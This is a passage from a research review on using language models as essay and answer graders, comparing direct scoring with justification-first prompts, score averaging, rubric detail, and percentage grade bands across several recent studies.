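The results changed when the grader had to name the better answer instead of scoring. Every small model was less accurate without an explanation. With the mean, which here combines the probabilities from both presentation orders, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, Prometheus's accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, far worse than guessing. Without an explanation, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench.

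Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts is harder than scoring one, and that a small model needs the written reasoning to do it at all, so the reasoning helps more than the narrower distribution hurts. Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench without any explanation when it scored both answers in one prompt. This supports their suggestion, because writing two scores is itself a small step of reasoning. Their suggestion also fits Feng and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself more often when it compared answers without explaining.

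### From preference pairs to marks

The main limitation for someone marking essays is that these datasets record which answer is better, not what mark it deserves. A grader that added two points to every score would have the same accuracy, so the experiment can't detect score inflation. The experiment also used four models that are now old and only one prompt design per setting, with a brief explanation and no score bands. A justification that takes each criterion in turn might have a different effect.

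Newer evidence supports using the mean, but not dropping the explanation. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of reading a score using six small open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their datasets included human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations, which are closer to marks than preference pairs are. The mean score had a higher rank correlation with the human ratings in most usable runs, but rank correlation can't detect score inflation either.

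### Which models reveal their score probabilities

Calculating the mean from a single run requires the probability of each possible score. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can get these probabilities. Companies that sell access to models usually call them log probabilities, and no longer provide them for many of the most capable models.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities whenever a model's built-in reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A designer who wants the distribution of possible scores from this family therefore has to give up both the strongest model and the built-in reasoning.

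Turning reasoning off may not be enough to get the probabilities needed to calculate a mean score. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users could get the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but several requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. The mean can't be calculated without those alternatives. At least one of these faults was temporary, as a later request for 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 succeeded.

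Claude models don't return log probabilities even through the interface Anthropic offers for software written for OpenAI's models, where *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for them as "Ignored". Google added log probabilities to Gemini in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. But a developer on Google's forum, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. That is one user's report, so it is worth testing a model before designing a grading system around its probabilities.

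### Averaging over several explanations

The alternative is to run the whole prompt several times, with a new explanation each time, and average the scores. This needs no token probabilities and also captures how scores vary between explanations, which Wang and colleagues' measurement left out.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging scores over repeated runs on RewardBench 2, where the grader picks the best of four answers. Their prompt asked for a short explanation and then a score from 1 to 10, and they switched off built-in reasoning. Averaging eight runs raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72.3% to 82.7%. Three runs gave about 70% of the gain. Eight runs cost about five times as much as one, rather than eight, because OpenAI's interface could return several responses while charging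 for the prompt only once. The Claude interface described above returns one response per call.

These gains look larger than they would under Wang and colleagues' scoring rule, because Lail and Markham counted every tie as wrong. Averaging reduced GPT-5.4's ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. If a coin toss had settled ties correctly half the time, accuracy would have risen from about 82% to 84%. The real benefit is probably between 2 and 10 points, since a coin toss can't pick a right answer when all the tied answers are wrong. Breaking ties is also less valuable for essay marks, where two essays may well deserve the same score, than in a contest with one winner.

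It is still unclear whether averaging recovers all the spread that an explanation removes. Lail and Markham did not test direct scoring or calculate a mean from token probabilities. In their data, the standard deviation of an answer's scores over eight runs averaged about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.8 for GPT-4o's direct scores in the earlier study. The models, questions and scales differ, so this is only weak evidence that a model's explanations may be too similar to restore its full initial uncertainty.

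Repeated runs can help even at temperature zero. Lail and Markham found that eight runs at that setting raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so the runs must have differed. They suspect the cause is tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic.

Averaging loses information if the software then deletes the individual scores. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) argues that averaging treats all variation as noise, when some of it may come from work that experts would mark differently. A marker could keep the separate scores and reread the essays whose scores vary most. But in Lail and Markham's data, variation was a weak sign of error. When a wrong judgment was compared with a right one, the wrong one had the more variable scores about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance.

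## Justification under vague and precise criteria

Wang and colleagues' scoring prompts did not describe what any score meant. More precise criteria may make a justification less necessary, because the grader has less to work out, but also more useful, because it has something definite to check. The results of three relevant experiments seem to conflict. In one, written reasons helped only when the prompt left out part of the marking standard. In another, they helped more on one quality after the researchers had made the rubric clearer. In the third, asking the model to reason in steps made the grading worse, even though the rubric described every score.

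### When the prompt settles most of the question

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers from BIGGEN-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task, such as following instructions and using tools. People wrote the benchmark's criteria by hand for each question. The full prompt included a reference answer that would score 5 and a description of each score from 1 to 5. Other versions left out the reference answer, replaced the specific criteria with MT-Bench's general ones, such as helpfulness, relevance and depth, or did both.

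The justification-first prompt asked for detailed feedback and then a score. For direct scoring, the team put the marker that introduces the score where the feedback would have gone, so the model had to continue with a number. The instruction to write feedback apparently stayed in the prompt. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of the written feedback, whereas in Chiang and Lee's experiment the instruction to explain changed too.

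GPT-4o scored every answer five times at a temperature of 1, and the team compared the average with human scores. They also ran the prompts on EvalBiasBench, which contains correct answers and biased ones. EvalBiasBench has no human scores, so the results there show only how repeatable the model's scores are. In each cell below, the first figure is for direct scoring and the second is for justification-first.

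| In the prompt | BIGGEN-Bench, correlation with humans | BIGGEN-Bench, alpha over five runs | EvalBiasBench, alpha over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific criteria and reference answer | 0.664 → 0.666 | 0.912 → 0.908 | 0.855 → 0.865 |
| General criteria and reference answer | 0.570 → 0.591 | 0.818 → 0.909 | 0.856 → 0.839 |
| Specific criteria only | 0.641 → 0.638 | 0.910 → 0.921 | 0.647 → 0.869 |
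| General criteria only | 0.422 → 0.487 | 0.833 → 0.896 | 0.650 → 0.811 |

On BIGGEN-Bench, the justification made no real difference to agreement with human scores when the prompt had specific criteria. When the prompt had only general criteria, the justification raised the correlation by 0.065, about a quarter of what the direct grader had lost without the specific criteria and the reference answer. At least for this model, including the specific criteria and reference answer therefore helped far more than asking for a justification.

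Wang and colleagues measured the spread of scores after a single explanation, which leaves out the variation between explanations. The alphas here include that variation because GPT-4o wrote new feedback on every run. The feedback still made scores more repeatable with general criteria, but with specific criteria they were already so repeatable that it could improve them only slightly.

On EvalBiasBench, when the prompt had specific criteria but no reference answer, asking for a justification raised alpha from 0.647 to 0.869. With a reference answer, the justification hardly mattered whichever criteria the prompt used. These results don't quite support Yamauchi and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning adds little once the prompt has clear score descriptions. The justification may help without a reference answer because the criteria describe what a biased answer looks like, but the grader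 still has to work out the correct one. A reference answer supplies it, and writing a justification gives the model room to work it out.

The study gives no confidence intervals, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise. It also compared direct and justified scores from only one grader, GPT-4o, on answers from models such as GPT-3.5.

### Averaging several scores

The benefit of a justification depends partly on how many scores the grader gives. Yamauchi and colleagues compared the average of five sampled scores with a single score from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. The table shows GPT-4o's correlation with human scores.

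| In the prompt | One score, direct | One score, justified | Average of five, direct | Average of five, justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific criteria and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| General criteria and reference answer | 0.507 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Specific criteria only | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| General criteria only | 0.378 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.487 |

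Averaging helped in every row. In the second row, the average of five direct scores had a correlation of 0.570, almost the same as one justified score, and required far less output because each direct score was only a number. In the last row, where the grader had neither specific criteria nor a reference answer, averaging made up only about half of the difference in correlation between a direct score and a justified one.

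A standard formula from test theory shows why the gains are modest. If each run's random error is independent of the others and unrelated to the human scores, then averaging $m$ runs changes the correlation from $r_1$ to

$$r_m = r_1 \sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the repeatability of a single run. With the full justified prompt, alpha was 0.908, so five runs should raise the correlation by a factor of about 1.04. Working back from 0.666 gives 0.641 for one sampled run, close to the 0.635 that greedy decoding achieved. Even an unlimited number of runs would only bring the correlation to about 0.67. The remaining disagreement with people is the same on every run, so averaging can't remove it.

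Some of the gain comes from the mean's fractional values, which the median and the most common score lack. With the full justified prompt, the mean of the five scores had a correlation of 0.666, compared with 0.648 for the median and 0.647 for the most common score.

Lail and Markham describe averaging as a way to reduce noise between calls, and task-specific criteria as a way to sharpen the differences between responses. The GPT-4o results fit this description, since five averaged scores with general criteria (0.591) still matched people less well than a single score with specific criteria (0.635).

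### When a clearer rubric still leaves work to do

Tseng, Akgun and Liu (2026), in *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, on a different task, rating questions that students in a university statistics course would attempt before being taught the material. The model gave each question a level from 1 to 3 for openness, meaning how freely students could answer, and another for depth, which ran from recall through application to analysis or evaluation. It used either the instructors' initial rubric or a revised one, and it either scored directly or justified its score first, which the team calls rationale-first. The table shows how often the model's level exactly matched the human one.

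| | Initial rubric, direct | Initial rubric, rationale-first | Revised rubric, direct | Revised rubric, rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 55.7% | 63.0% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| Depth | 70.5% | 87.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

For depth, as in BIGGEN-Bench, giving reasons helped under the vague rubric and added nothing under the precise one. For openness, giving reasons appeared to help more after the rubric was revised.

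The revision came from a study of the grader's mistakes. On depth, GPT-5.1 had treated words such as "explain" and "why" as signs of analysis, even when a question only tested understanding. The revised rubric drew the boundary between the upper two levels at whether the student has to make a decision:

> Level 2: interpretation without a decision.
>
> Level 3: a decision with a justification.

Under that rule, a made-up question such as "What does this coefficient mean for the risk of a breach?" belongs at level 2, while one such as "Should the company drop this predictor from its model, and why?" belongs at level 3.

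GPT-5.1 had given low openness levels to questions with a standard answer, including true-or-false questions that also asked for a justification. The instructors counted such questions as open because they cared about whether students had to produce their own reasoning. The revised rubric made this explicit and listed what counted as evidence for each level.

The rationale-first prompt also required much more than an explanation. For openness, the grader had to list plausible answers, estimate how wide their range was, and check whether they differed in substance or only in wording. For depth, it had to classify the kind of thinking the question required before choosing a level. These steps contain part of the marking standard, so the two halves of the experiment overlap.

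That overlap may explain the results for depth. If the rubric already contains a decision rule, a second one in the rationale instructions is redundant. To score openness, the grader needs a definition but must also think of the answers a student might give, which no general rubric can list in advance.

#### What the error sizes add

Exact agreement hides much of what the rationale did for openness under the initial rubric. On a three-level scale, an error is either one level or two. If $a$ is the share of questions with a one-level error and $b$ the share with a two-level error, then

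$$\text{mean absolute error} = a + 2b, \qquad \text{mean squared error} = a + 4b$$

With direct scoring, these were 0.66 and 1.08, which gives $b = 0.21$, so GPT-5.1 placed about a fifth of the questions at the opposite end of the scale from the human rater, always too low. With a rationale, the agreement rate rose by only seven points, but both errors were 0.37, so $b$ was zero and GPT-5.1 placed no questions at the opposite end.

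However, the reported percentages don't match the described number of questions. Tseng and colleagues describe both methods as scoring the same pool of about 120 questions, so one question is worth about 0.8 percentage points. But agreement on clarity, another quality in the rubric, was 98.4% for direct scoring and 98.1% for rationale-first, a smaller difference than one question would make. The initial-rubric results fit 61 questions (or 122) for direct scoring and 54 (or 108) for rationale-first.

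On openness, that would mean the matches stayed at 34 while the total fell from 61 to 54, so missing questions could account for the whole rise in agreement. They couldn't account for the loss of the two-level errors, because there would have been 13 of those and only seven missing questions. On depth, the matches would have risen from 43 to 47 even with fewer questions, so at least some of that improvement is real. The revised-rubric percentages don't fit a single total either, which makes the rise from 83.3% to 94.5% less certain than it looks.

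#### How much credit the new rubric deserves

The increase from 55.7% to 83.3% on openness compares results on different sets of questions. GPT-5.1 generated a new pool for each rubric, using that rubric as a guide, then discarded questions on which its own scores and pairwise comparisons disagreed. The clearer rubric may have produced questions that were easier to classify, as well as making the grader better at classifying them.

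The raters also used the new rubric, so the human standard changed too. Agreement between the two instructors rose slightly, from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.78, so the revision seems to have helped people as well. Some of the improvement in human agreement could come from people interpreting the scale more like the model did.

The study also reports agreement of 98% to 100% on relevance and clarity, and attributes this to both being easy to judge. A simpler explanation is that the filter had already removed every question that GPT-5.1 rated below the top level on either quality, leaving almost nothing to disagree about.

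### When asking for steps makes grading worse

The third experiment kept the criteria the same and changed the instructions around them. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, score 1,500 narratives by American students in grades 6 to 8. The rubric described every score from 0 to 4 in detail. Two trained raters had scored each narrative and agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 in every grade.

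The study presents its six conditions as three ordinary prompting methods, each with and without evidence-centred design, an approach from educational testing in which the designer states what a score claims about a student and what evidence would support that claim. The labels don't show that all three evidence-centred prompts, including the one labelled "zero-shot", made the grader write down the evidence it had observed and a rationale before giving the score. The ordinary zero-shot prompt asked only for a score.

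| Prompt | What it asked for before the score | Grade 6 kappa | Grade 7 kappa | Grade 8 kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero-shot | Nothing | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.639 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | Five general steps | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Evidence-centred zero-shot | Evidence and rationale | 0.679 | 0.727 | 0.706 |
| Evidence-centred chain-of-thought | Evidence and rationale, following the five steps | 0.654 | 0.622 | 0.671 |
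| Ordinary with scored examples | Nothing | 0.700 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| Evidence-centred with annotated examples | Evidence and rationale | 0.814 | 0.845 | 0.886 |

Ordinary chain-of-thought was the weakest condition in every grade. The cause seems to be its particular steps, which told the model to judge the narrative's clarity, then its development, organisation and language, and finally to assign a score. The results don't show that written reasons harm grading, because the evidence-centred zero-shot prompt also required them and did better than the ordinary zero-shot prompt.

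The best-controlled test of those five steps compares the two evidence-centred prompts without examples. Both had the same rubric and required the same written evidence and rationale, so the steps were almost the only difference. Adding them lowered kappa by 0.025, 0.105 and 0.035 in the three grades. The drop was larger with the ordinary prompts, at 0.09 to 0.13, but their chain-of-thought version also told the model it was an expert assessor.

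The chain-of-thought steps worsened central tendency, the clustering of scores near the middle of the scale. People gave 20% of the narratives a score of 2. The ordinary zero-shot prompt gave that score to 50%, and ordinary chain-of-thought raised the share to 59%. The effect was strongest on the best work. Of the 294 narratives that people scored 4, 146 received a 2 from the ordinary zero-shot grader, 239 from the chain-of-thought grader, and 115 from the evidence-centred zero-shot grader.

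A simple correction couldn't fix this, because the steps also made the grader worse at ranking the narratives. In grade 7, its rank correlation with human scores fell from 0.730 to 0.607. The grader also became slightly harsher, averaging 1.72 with the steps and 1.83 without them, compared with a human average of 1.99.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be less useful when the model has no well-specified standard to apply. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chain-of-thought prompt contained the full rubric. More likely, the prompt's reasoning steps drew the model's attention away from the rubric. The rubric's levels differ in things like dialogue, pacing and use of the source story, none of which the steps mention. A general review of strengths and weaknesses will usually find some of each, and a mixed review suggests a middle score.

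The evidence-centred prompts asked the model to identify features named in the rubric and, for a borderline narrative, to explain why the neighbouring score fitted less well. They also warned it not to reward length for its own sake. The study didn't test these instructions separately, so any of them could account for the improvement over the ordinary prompt.

Asking for an explanation first may not always improve a model's grading of medical conversations. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, to judge whether answers in HealthBench met criteria that physicians had also judged. HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, had the lowest human agreement of the six prompts they tried. Its macro F1 (an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to both verdicts) was 0.619, which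 was 0.062 below that of a prompt that used the original guideline and asked only for a verdict. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the explanation may not have caused the gap.

### Why the experiments disagree

Precise criteria and written reasons may help a grader in the same way, so that a grader with one doesn't need the other. This explanation fits Yamauchi and colleagues' results most directly. It also fits Tseng and colleagues' results for depth, but not their results for openness if the gain under the revised rubric is real. The narratives provide no test of it because every prompt contained the same rubric.

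The content of a model's justification probably matters as much as whether it gives one. GPT-5.1 had to follow steps a researcher had designed for each quality, while the weakest narrative grader followed steps that would suit almost any piece of writing. GPT-4o wrote free-form feedback and was told to base it strictly on the rubric when it had one. The narrative study supports this explanation for one model and task, since general steps hurt grading and the evidence-centred instructions seemed to help. None of the three studies compared a plain request to explain with criterion-specific steps under both a vague and a precise rubric.

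The kind of judgment may also matter. Listing the answers that students might give, or working out the correct answer when the prompt doesn't provide one, takes several steps that a grader can't easily do when it outputs only a number. Checking an answer against a reference takes fewer steps. This would explain why reasons helped with openness and with EvalBiasBench when it had no reference answer. But the researchers didn't deliberately vary how much working out each task required, so the pattern is only suggestive.

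The models also differ, and none of the studies compared direct and justified scores across several models. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers in every condition, so the five steps redirected reasoning it was already doing. GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning, so it gave its direct scores without any working. Tseng and colleagues don't report the reasoning setting for GPT-5.1.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that the effect of asking for reasoning can vary widely between models. They added a chain-of-thought instruction to a detailed prompt for rating dialogue, then measured how consistent seven models' scores stayed when the prompt contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The instruction made Llama-4-Maverick more consistent on four of five qualities and GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five.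 Although Choi and colleagues describe the overall effect as an improvement, consistency fell in 22 of the 35 combinations of model and quality and rose in only 12. The test measured sensitivity to wording, not agreement with humans, but the differences between models make a result from one a poor guide to another.

Finally, the studies measured success differently. The BIGGEN-Bench results are correlations, which can stay high even when scores are inflated or bunched together, whereas exact agreement and weighted kappa fall when a good narrative receives a 2 instead of a 4. A justification that left GPT-4o's correlation unchanged could still have moved its scores closer to the human ones or further away. The difference in measures can't explain the whole disagreement, since the five steps also lowered the rank correlation for narratives.

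### How much of the scale to describe

If the criteria matter more than the justification, a prompt designer needs to know how detailed to make them. Yamauchi and colleagues removed some of the score descriptions from the BIGGEN-Bench prompt and found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, and gave the highest correlation with human scores of any version they tried. The model could apparently infer the middle scores from the descriptions of the lowest and highest.

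The criteria for each question still named the quality to judge, which probably made this easier. Correlation is also a lenient test of how a grader uses the middle levels. A grader could give a 3 to everything people scored 2 and a 4 to everything they scored 3, and its correlation with their scores might barely drop. When the exact level matters, as it did for Tseng and colleagues, a clear boundary between neighbouring levels may be worth the extra words.

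Shortening the descriptions also saves effort. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) compared a 375-word rubric, a 78-word version and no rubric on 12,100 English essays by second-language learners. The short version described each score from 0 to 5 in one sentence or less, such as "Weak response with poor organization, insufficient examples, and frequent language errors" for a 2. The graders gave scores without reasons.

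For three of the four models, the short rubric was almost as good as the long one. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B did slightly better with the long one, but the difference in weighted kappa was below 0.01, and GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference. All three did better with either rubric than with none. But Gemini 1.5 Flash gave higher scores and agreed less with the experts as the rubric became more detailed.

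These are small models from 2024, and the best agreement was only about 0.6. The experts' marks were also available only as low, medium or high, so Yoshida had to merge the models' scores into three groups (0 to 2, 3, and 4 to 5). The experiment therefore can't show whether the longer descriptions helped the models distinguish a 4 from a 5, which is one of the main reasons to write them.

Worked examples can also show the model where one score ends and the next begins. In the narrative study, adding five scored examples, one for each score, raised the ordinary prompt's kappa from 0.626 to 0.700 in grade 6. The evidence-centred prompt used the same five narratives but explained why each had earned its score, and its kappa was 0.814. This was by far the strongest result in the study, and the share of 2s fell to 32%, though the rest of the prompt differed too. An annotated example shows the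 model how to apply a score description to a real piece of work and what a useful justification looks like.

Making a rubric more precise doesn't always bring a model's scores closer to human scores. Han and Kim found the parts of a rubric on which their five models disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human scores. On a set of news summaries, the rewrite raised agreement between the models by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha). Rewriting the same number of other clauses had little effect, so the procedure had found real ambiguities. But the models' rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

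Tseng and colleagues revised their rubric after comparing the model's levels with the instructors', so they knew which meaning the instructors intended. Claude Opus 5.5 had only the models' disagreements to work from, so it could clarify an ambiguous clause but could not check whether its chosen meaning matched the experts'.

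## Percentage bands in marking undergraduate essays

British universities usually mark essays out of 100 and group the marks into degree classes. A First is 70 or above, an upper second (2:1) is 60 to 69, a lower second (2:2) is 50 to 59 and a third is 40 to 49. The sample history prompt uses these ranges as its bands. The experiment that comes closest to testing that prompt's whole design is in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, June 2026).

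GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 psychology essays from three UK universities. Each model marked every essay with 27 prompts, one for each combination of three prompt parts that had three versions each.

| Part of the prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | A summary of the grade boundaries | The full rubric for the assignment |
| Usual spread of marks | Nothing | Base rates, such as about 25% of essays getting a First | Base rates and a warning that language models compress scores towards the mean |
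| Scoring strategy | Direct | Analytic | Band-then-mark |

In direct scoring, the model gave a mark without structured reasoning. In the analytic strategy, it judged the essay's substance, use of evidence and clarity separately before settling on one mark. In the band-then-mark strategy, which Corsi and colleagues call deliberative, it picked a grade band, weighed the evidence for and against that band, and then chose a mark within it.

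### The best and worst prompts

The team measured each prompt by its root mean squared error against the human marks. For comparison, it calculated the error that would result from giving every essay its university's average mark.

| University | Error of giving everyone the average | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.95 | 5.84 (Gemini: full rubric, base rates and warning, direct) | 10.94 (Claude: no criteria, no base rates, direct) |
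| B | 11.44 | 9.74 (GPT: full rubric, no base rates, band-then-mark) | 13.89 (Gemini: full rubric, base rates, direct) |
| C | 7.02 | 6.40 (Gemini: no criteria, base rates and warning, direct) | 10.19 (Claude: no criteria, no base rates, analytic) |

Only one of the three best-performing prompts asked the model to choose a band before giving a mark. The other two asked for a mark directly, and one of those included no criteria. The best and worst results at each university also came from different models, so the gap of about four or five marks between them does not measure the gain from rewording the prompt for a single model.

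Corsi and colleagues argue that the worst prompts destroy information that the simple average preserves. That may be too strong. If $b$ is the mean bias, $s_g$ and $s_h$ are the standard deviations of the grader's and the human marks, and $r$ is their correlation, then

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s_g^2 + s_h^2 - 2\,r\,s_g s_h$$

Bias alone can produce a large error, as it did for Grader A, which ranked its essays perfectly but marked them all 8 points too high. The paper gives neither the bias nor the correlation for these prompts, so Claude's error of 10.94 could reflect poor judgment or just a harsh standard.

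An error below the baseline is more informative because it sets a minimum for the correlation between the model's marks and the human ones. If the correlation is $r$ and the human marks have standard deviation $s_h$, the lowest possible error is $s_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Gemini's error of 5.84 at University A therefore implies a correlation of at least 0.54.

Even that figure is probably too favourable, because the team chose the winners on the same essays it used to measure them. Each university had 81 combinations of model and prompt, and the one with the lowest error likely did well partly because it happened to suit those essays, an advantage that won't carry over to new essays. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this and set aside another 611 essays for a later test.

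The samples may also be smaller than they seem. The paper gives a figure of about 50 essays per university, but at University C the best prompt put 50.0% of essays in the right class and the worst put 32.4%. Those percentages match 17 and 11 essays out of 34, and no total near 50 would produce both. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from the same project, lists 133 essays from Cambridge, 172 from Nottingham and 456 from Manchester Metropolitan. A fifth of each would be about 27, 34 and 91. University A's percentages, 74.1% and 48.1%, match 20 and 13 essays out of 27, so University A is probably Cambridge.

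### Which part of the prompt mattered

For each model, the team calculated how much of the variation in error across the 27 prompts came from each part. If $e_j$ is the error of prompt $j$, $\bar e$ is the average error, and $\bar e_k$ is the average for the nine prompts that share version $k$ of a part, the share is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{9\sum_{k=1}^{3}(\bar e_k - \bar e)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{27}(e_j - \bar e)^2}$$

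The table gives the statistically significant shares, with 95% intervals.

| Part of the prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | not significant | not significant | 57% (29 to 78) |
| Usual spread of marks | 24% (3 to 48) | not significant | not significant |
| Scoring strategy | 32% (6 to 56) | 35% (8 to 60) | not significant |

A share shows that a part of the prompt made a difference, but not which version of that part was best, and the paper doesn't give the average error for each version. GPT's 35% could mean that band-then-mark helped it, that band-then-mark hurt it, or that the analytic strategy performed differently from the other two. It is also 35% of a small amount. In an analysis of individual essays, the prompt explained 0.4% of the variation in GPT's marks, compared with 1.2% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini.

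Corsi and colleagues conclude that no single prompt design suits every model. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the shares differ between models. A part of the prompt can have a significant effect for one model and a similar effect that falls just short of significance for another, especially when the intervals are this wide.

A winning prompt's features also don't reliably explain why it won. Both of Gemini's winning prompts used direct scoring and the warning about compression, but neither the scoring strategy nor the information about the spread had a significant effect on Gemini's errors overall. With Gemini, the prompt that came first at University A had the same design as the one that came last at University B, except that it included the warning.

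### The band and the reasons

A band-then-mark prompt asks for a band and reasons, while direct scoring asks for neither. If the band-then-mark prompt does better, either addition could be the cause. The analytic prompts can't show which, because they ask for reasons about three separate qualities instead of reasons for and against a band. A cleaner experiment would compare four prompts: one with neither addition, one with only the band, one with only the reasons, and one with both.

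The criteria also complicate the comparison between direct-scoring and band-then-mark prompts. Some direct-scoring prompts contained bands too, because their criteria included a summary of grade boundaries. Some band-then-mark prompts had no criteria, so the model had to rely on its training for what a 2:1 is.

The order differs from the sample prompt as well. With $x$ for the prompt and essay, $b$ now for the band, $r$ for the reasons and $s$ for the mark,

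$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_b P(b \mid x) \sum_r P(r \mid x, b)\, P(s \mid x, b, r)$$

The model writes the band before the reasons. If it then keeps to that band, the reasons can change the mark from 62 to 68 but can't raise the essay from a 2:1 to a First. A reasoning model might weigh the evidence before it starts its answer, but Corsi and colleagues don't report the reasoning settings. They also didn't test asking for the evidence first, then the band, then the mark.

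Graders who choose a band first can still disagree widely if the rules don't make clear which band applies. Examiners for the Thai bar examination pick one of eight official bands, then a score within its range. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models applied these bands to the same 15 answers. The rules don't cover answers that reach the right conclusion but leave out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

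The tiers allow a compromise, because a correct answer with "some" reasoning earns 2 to 5 and one with "acceptable" reasoning earns 5 or 6. Yet only three of the 26 models scored these answers between the stricter examiner and the two more generous ones, while 22 came close to the generous examiners and none matched the stricter one. Every model used the tiers, so the study can't show whether a plain scale would have produced a smaller gap. But it does show that someone looking only at agreement among models could miss an unclear boundary that divides experts.

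### How closely the marks crowd together

OpRaise took the prompts that did best on the first 153 essays and applied them to all 761. A weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the right degree class for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The 761 include the essays used to choose the prompts, so this test is better than the first but not fully independent. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* suggests that accuracy varied because Cambridge had the narrowest range of grades and Manchester Metropolitan the widest. With a narrow range, a grader can be right more often just by giving most essays a 2:1.

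When OpRaise had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%. But the models' marks varied less from essay to essay than the human marks did, with a spread 0.47 to 0.82 times as large. On average, every model marked several points below the human mark when that was 75, and several points above it when it was 50.

Part of that last pattern would appear with any second marker. An essay that got 75 is more likely to have had a generous marker than a harsh one, so another person would tend to mark it lower. The narrow spread is stronger evidence of central tendency, because marks from two equally good human markers should have about the same spread.

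Choosing prompts for the lowest root mean squared error may have made the crowding worse, because that measure favours prompts that crowd the marks. The error is lowest when $s_g = r\,s_h$, so a grader with a correlation of 0.5 minimises its error by using only half the human spread. If the human standard deviation is 10, that grader has an error of 8.7. If it uses the full spread, its error is 10, the same as giving everyone the average.

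Gemini's marks at Cambridge had the narrowest spread in the study, at 0.47. If Cambridge is University A, those marks may well have come from the winning prompt there, which included a warning that language models compress their scores.

### How bands could reduce crowding or create it

A scale of 0 to 100 without level descriptions doesn't define what an essay needs to earn a 75. A description such as "70+: demonstrates critical analysis and original insight" gives the model a basis for awarding a mark that high. Choosing the band first could also help, because once the model has chosen a First (70 or above), it can't give a cautious 66.

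Bands may instead crowd marks together when their descriptions are vague. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, suspect that models struggle to separate levels whose descriptions differ only in words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". A model may then settle on a middle level, much as GPT-OSS-120B gave a 2 to 59% of the narratives it graded when it followed general reasoning steps. Marks can also crowd together inside a band. A model that gives 65 to every essay it considers a 2:1 can put them all in the right class but miss the difference between a 62 and a 68.

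#### Telling the grader the usual marks

Base rates are meant to stop a grader from avoiding the top and bottom of the scale. If a model almost never awards a First, telling it that a quarter of students get one should make it award more. But the same information can also pull the marks of individual essays towards the middle.

Suppose 25% of essays are Firsts and 50% are 2:1s, and that an essay's qualities are one and a half times as likely in a First as in a 2:1. A grader without these base rates might reasonably choose a First. Once they are included, the odds of a First against a 2:1 are $0.25 \times 1.5$ to $0.5$, or 3 to 4, so the better guess is a 2:1. Choosing the likelier class is sensible for one essay, but a grader that does so for every essay will award too few Firsts.

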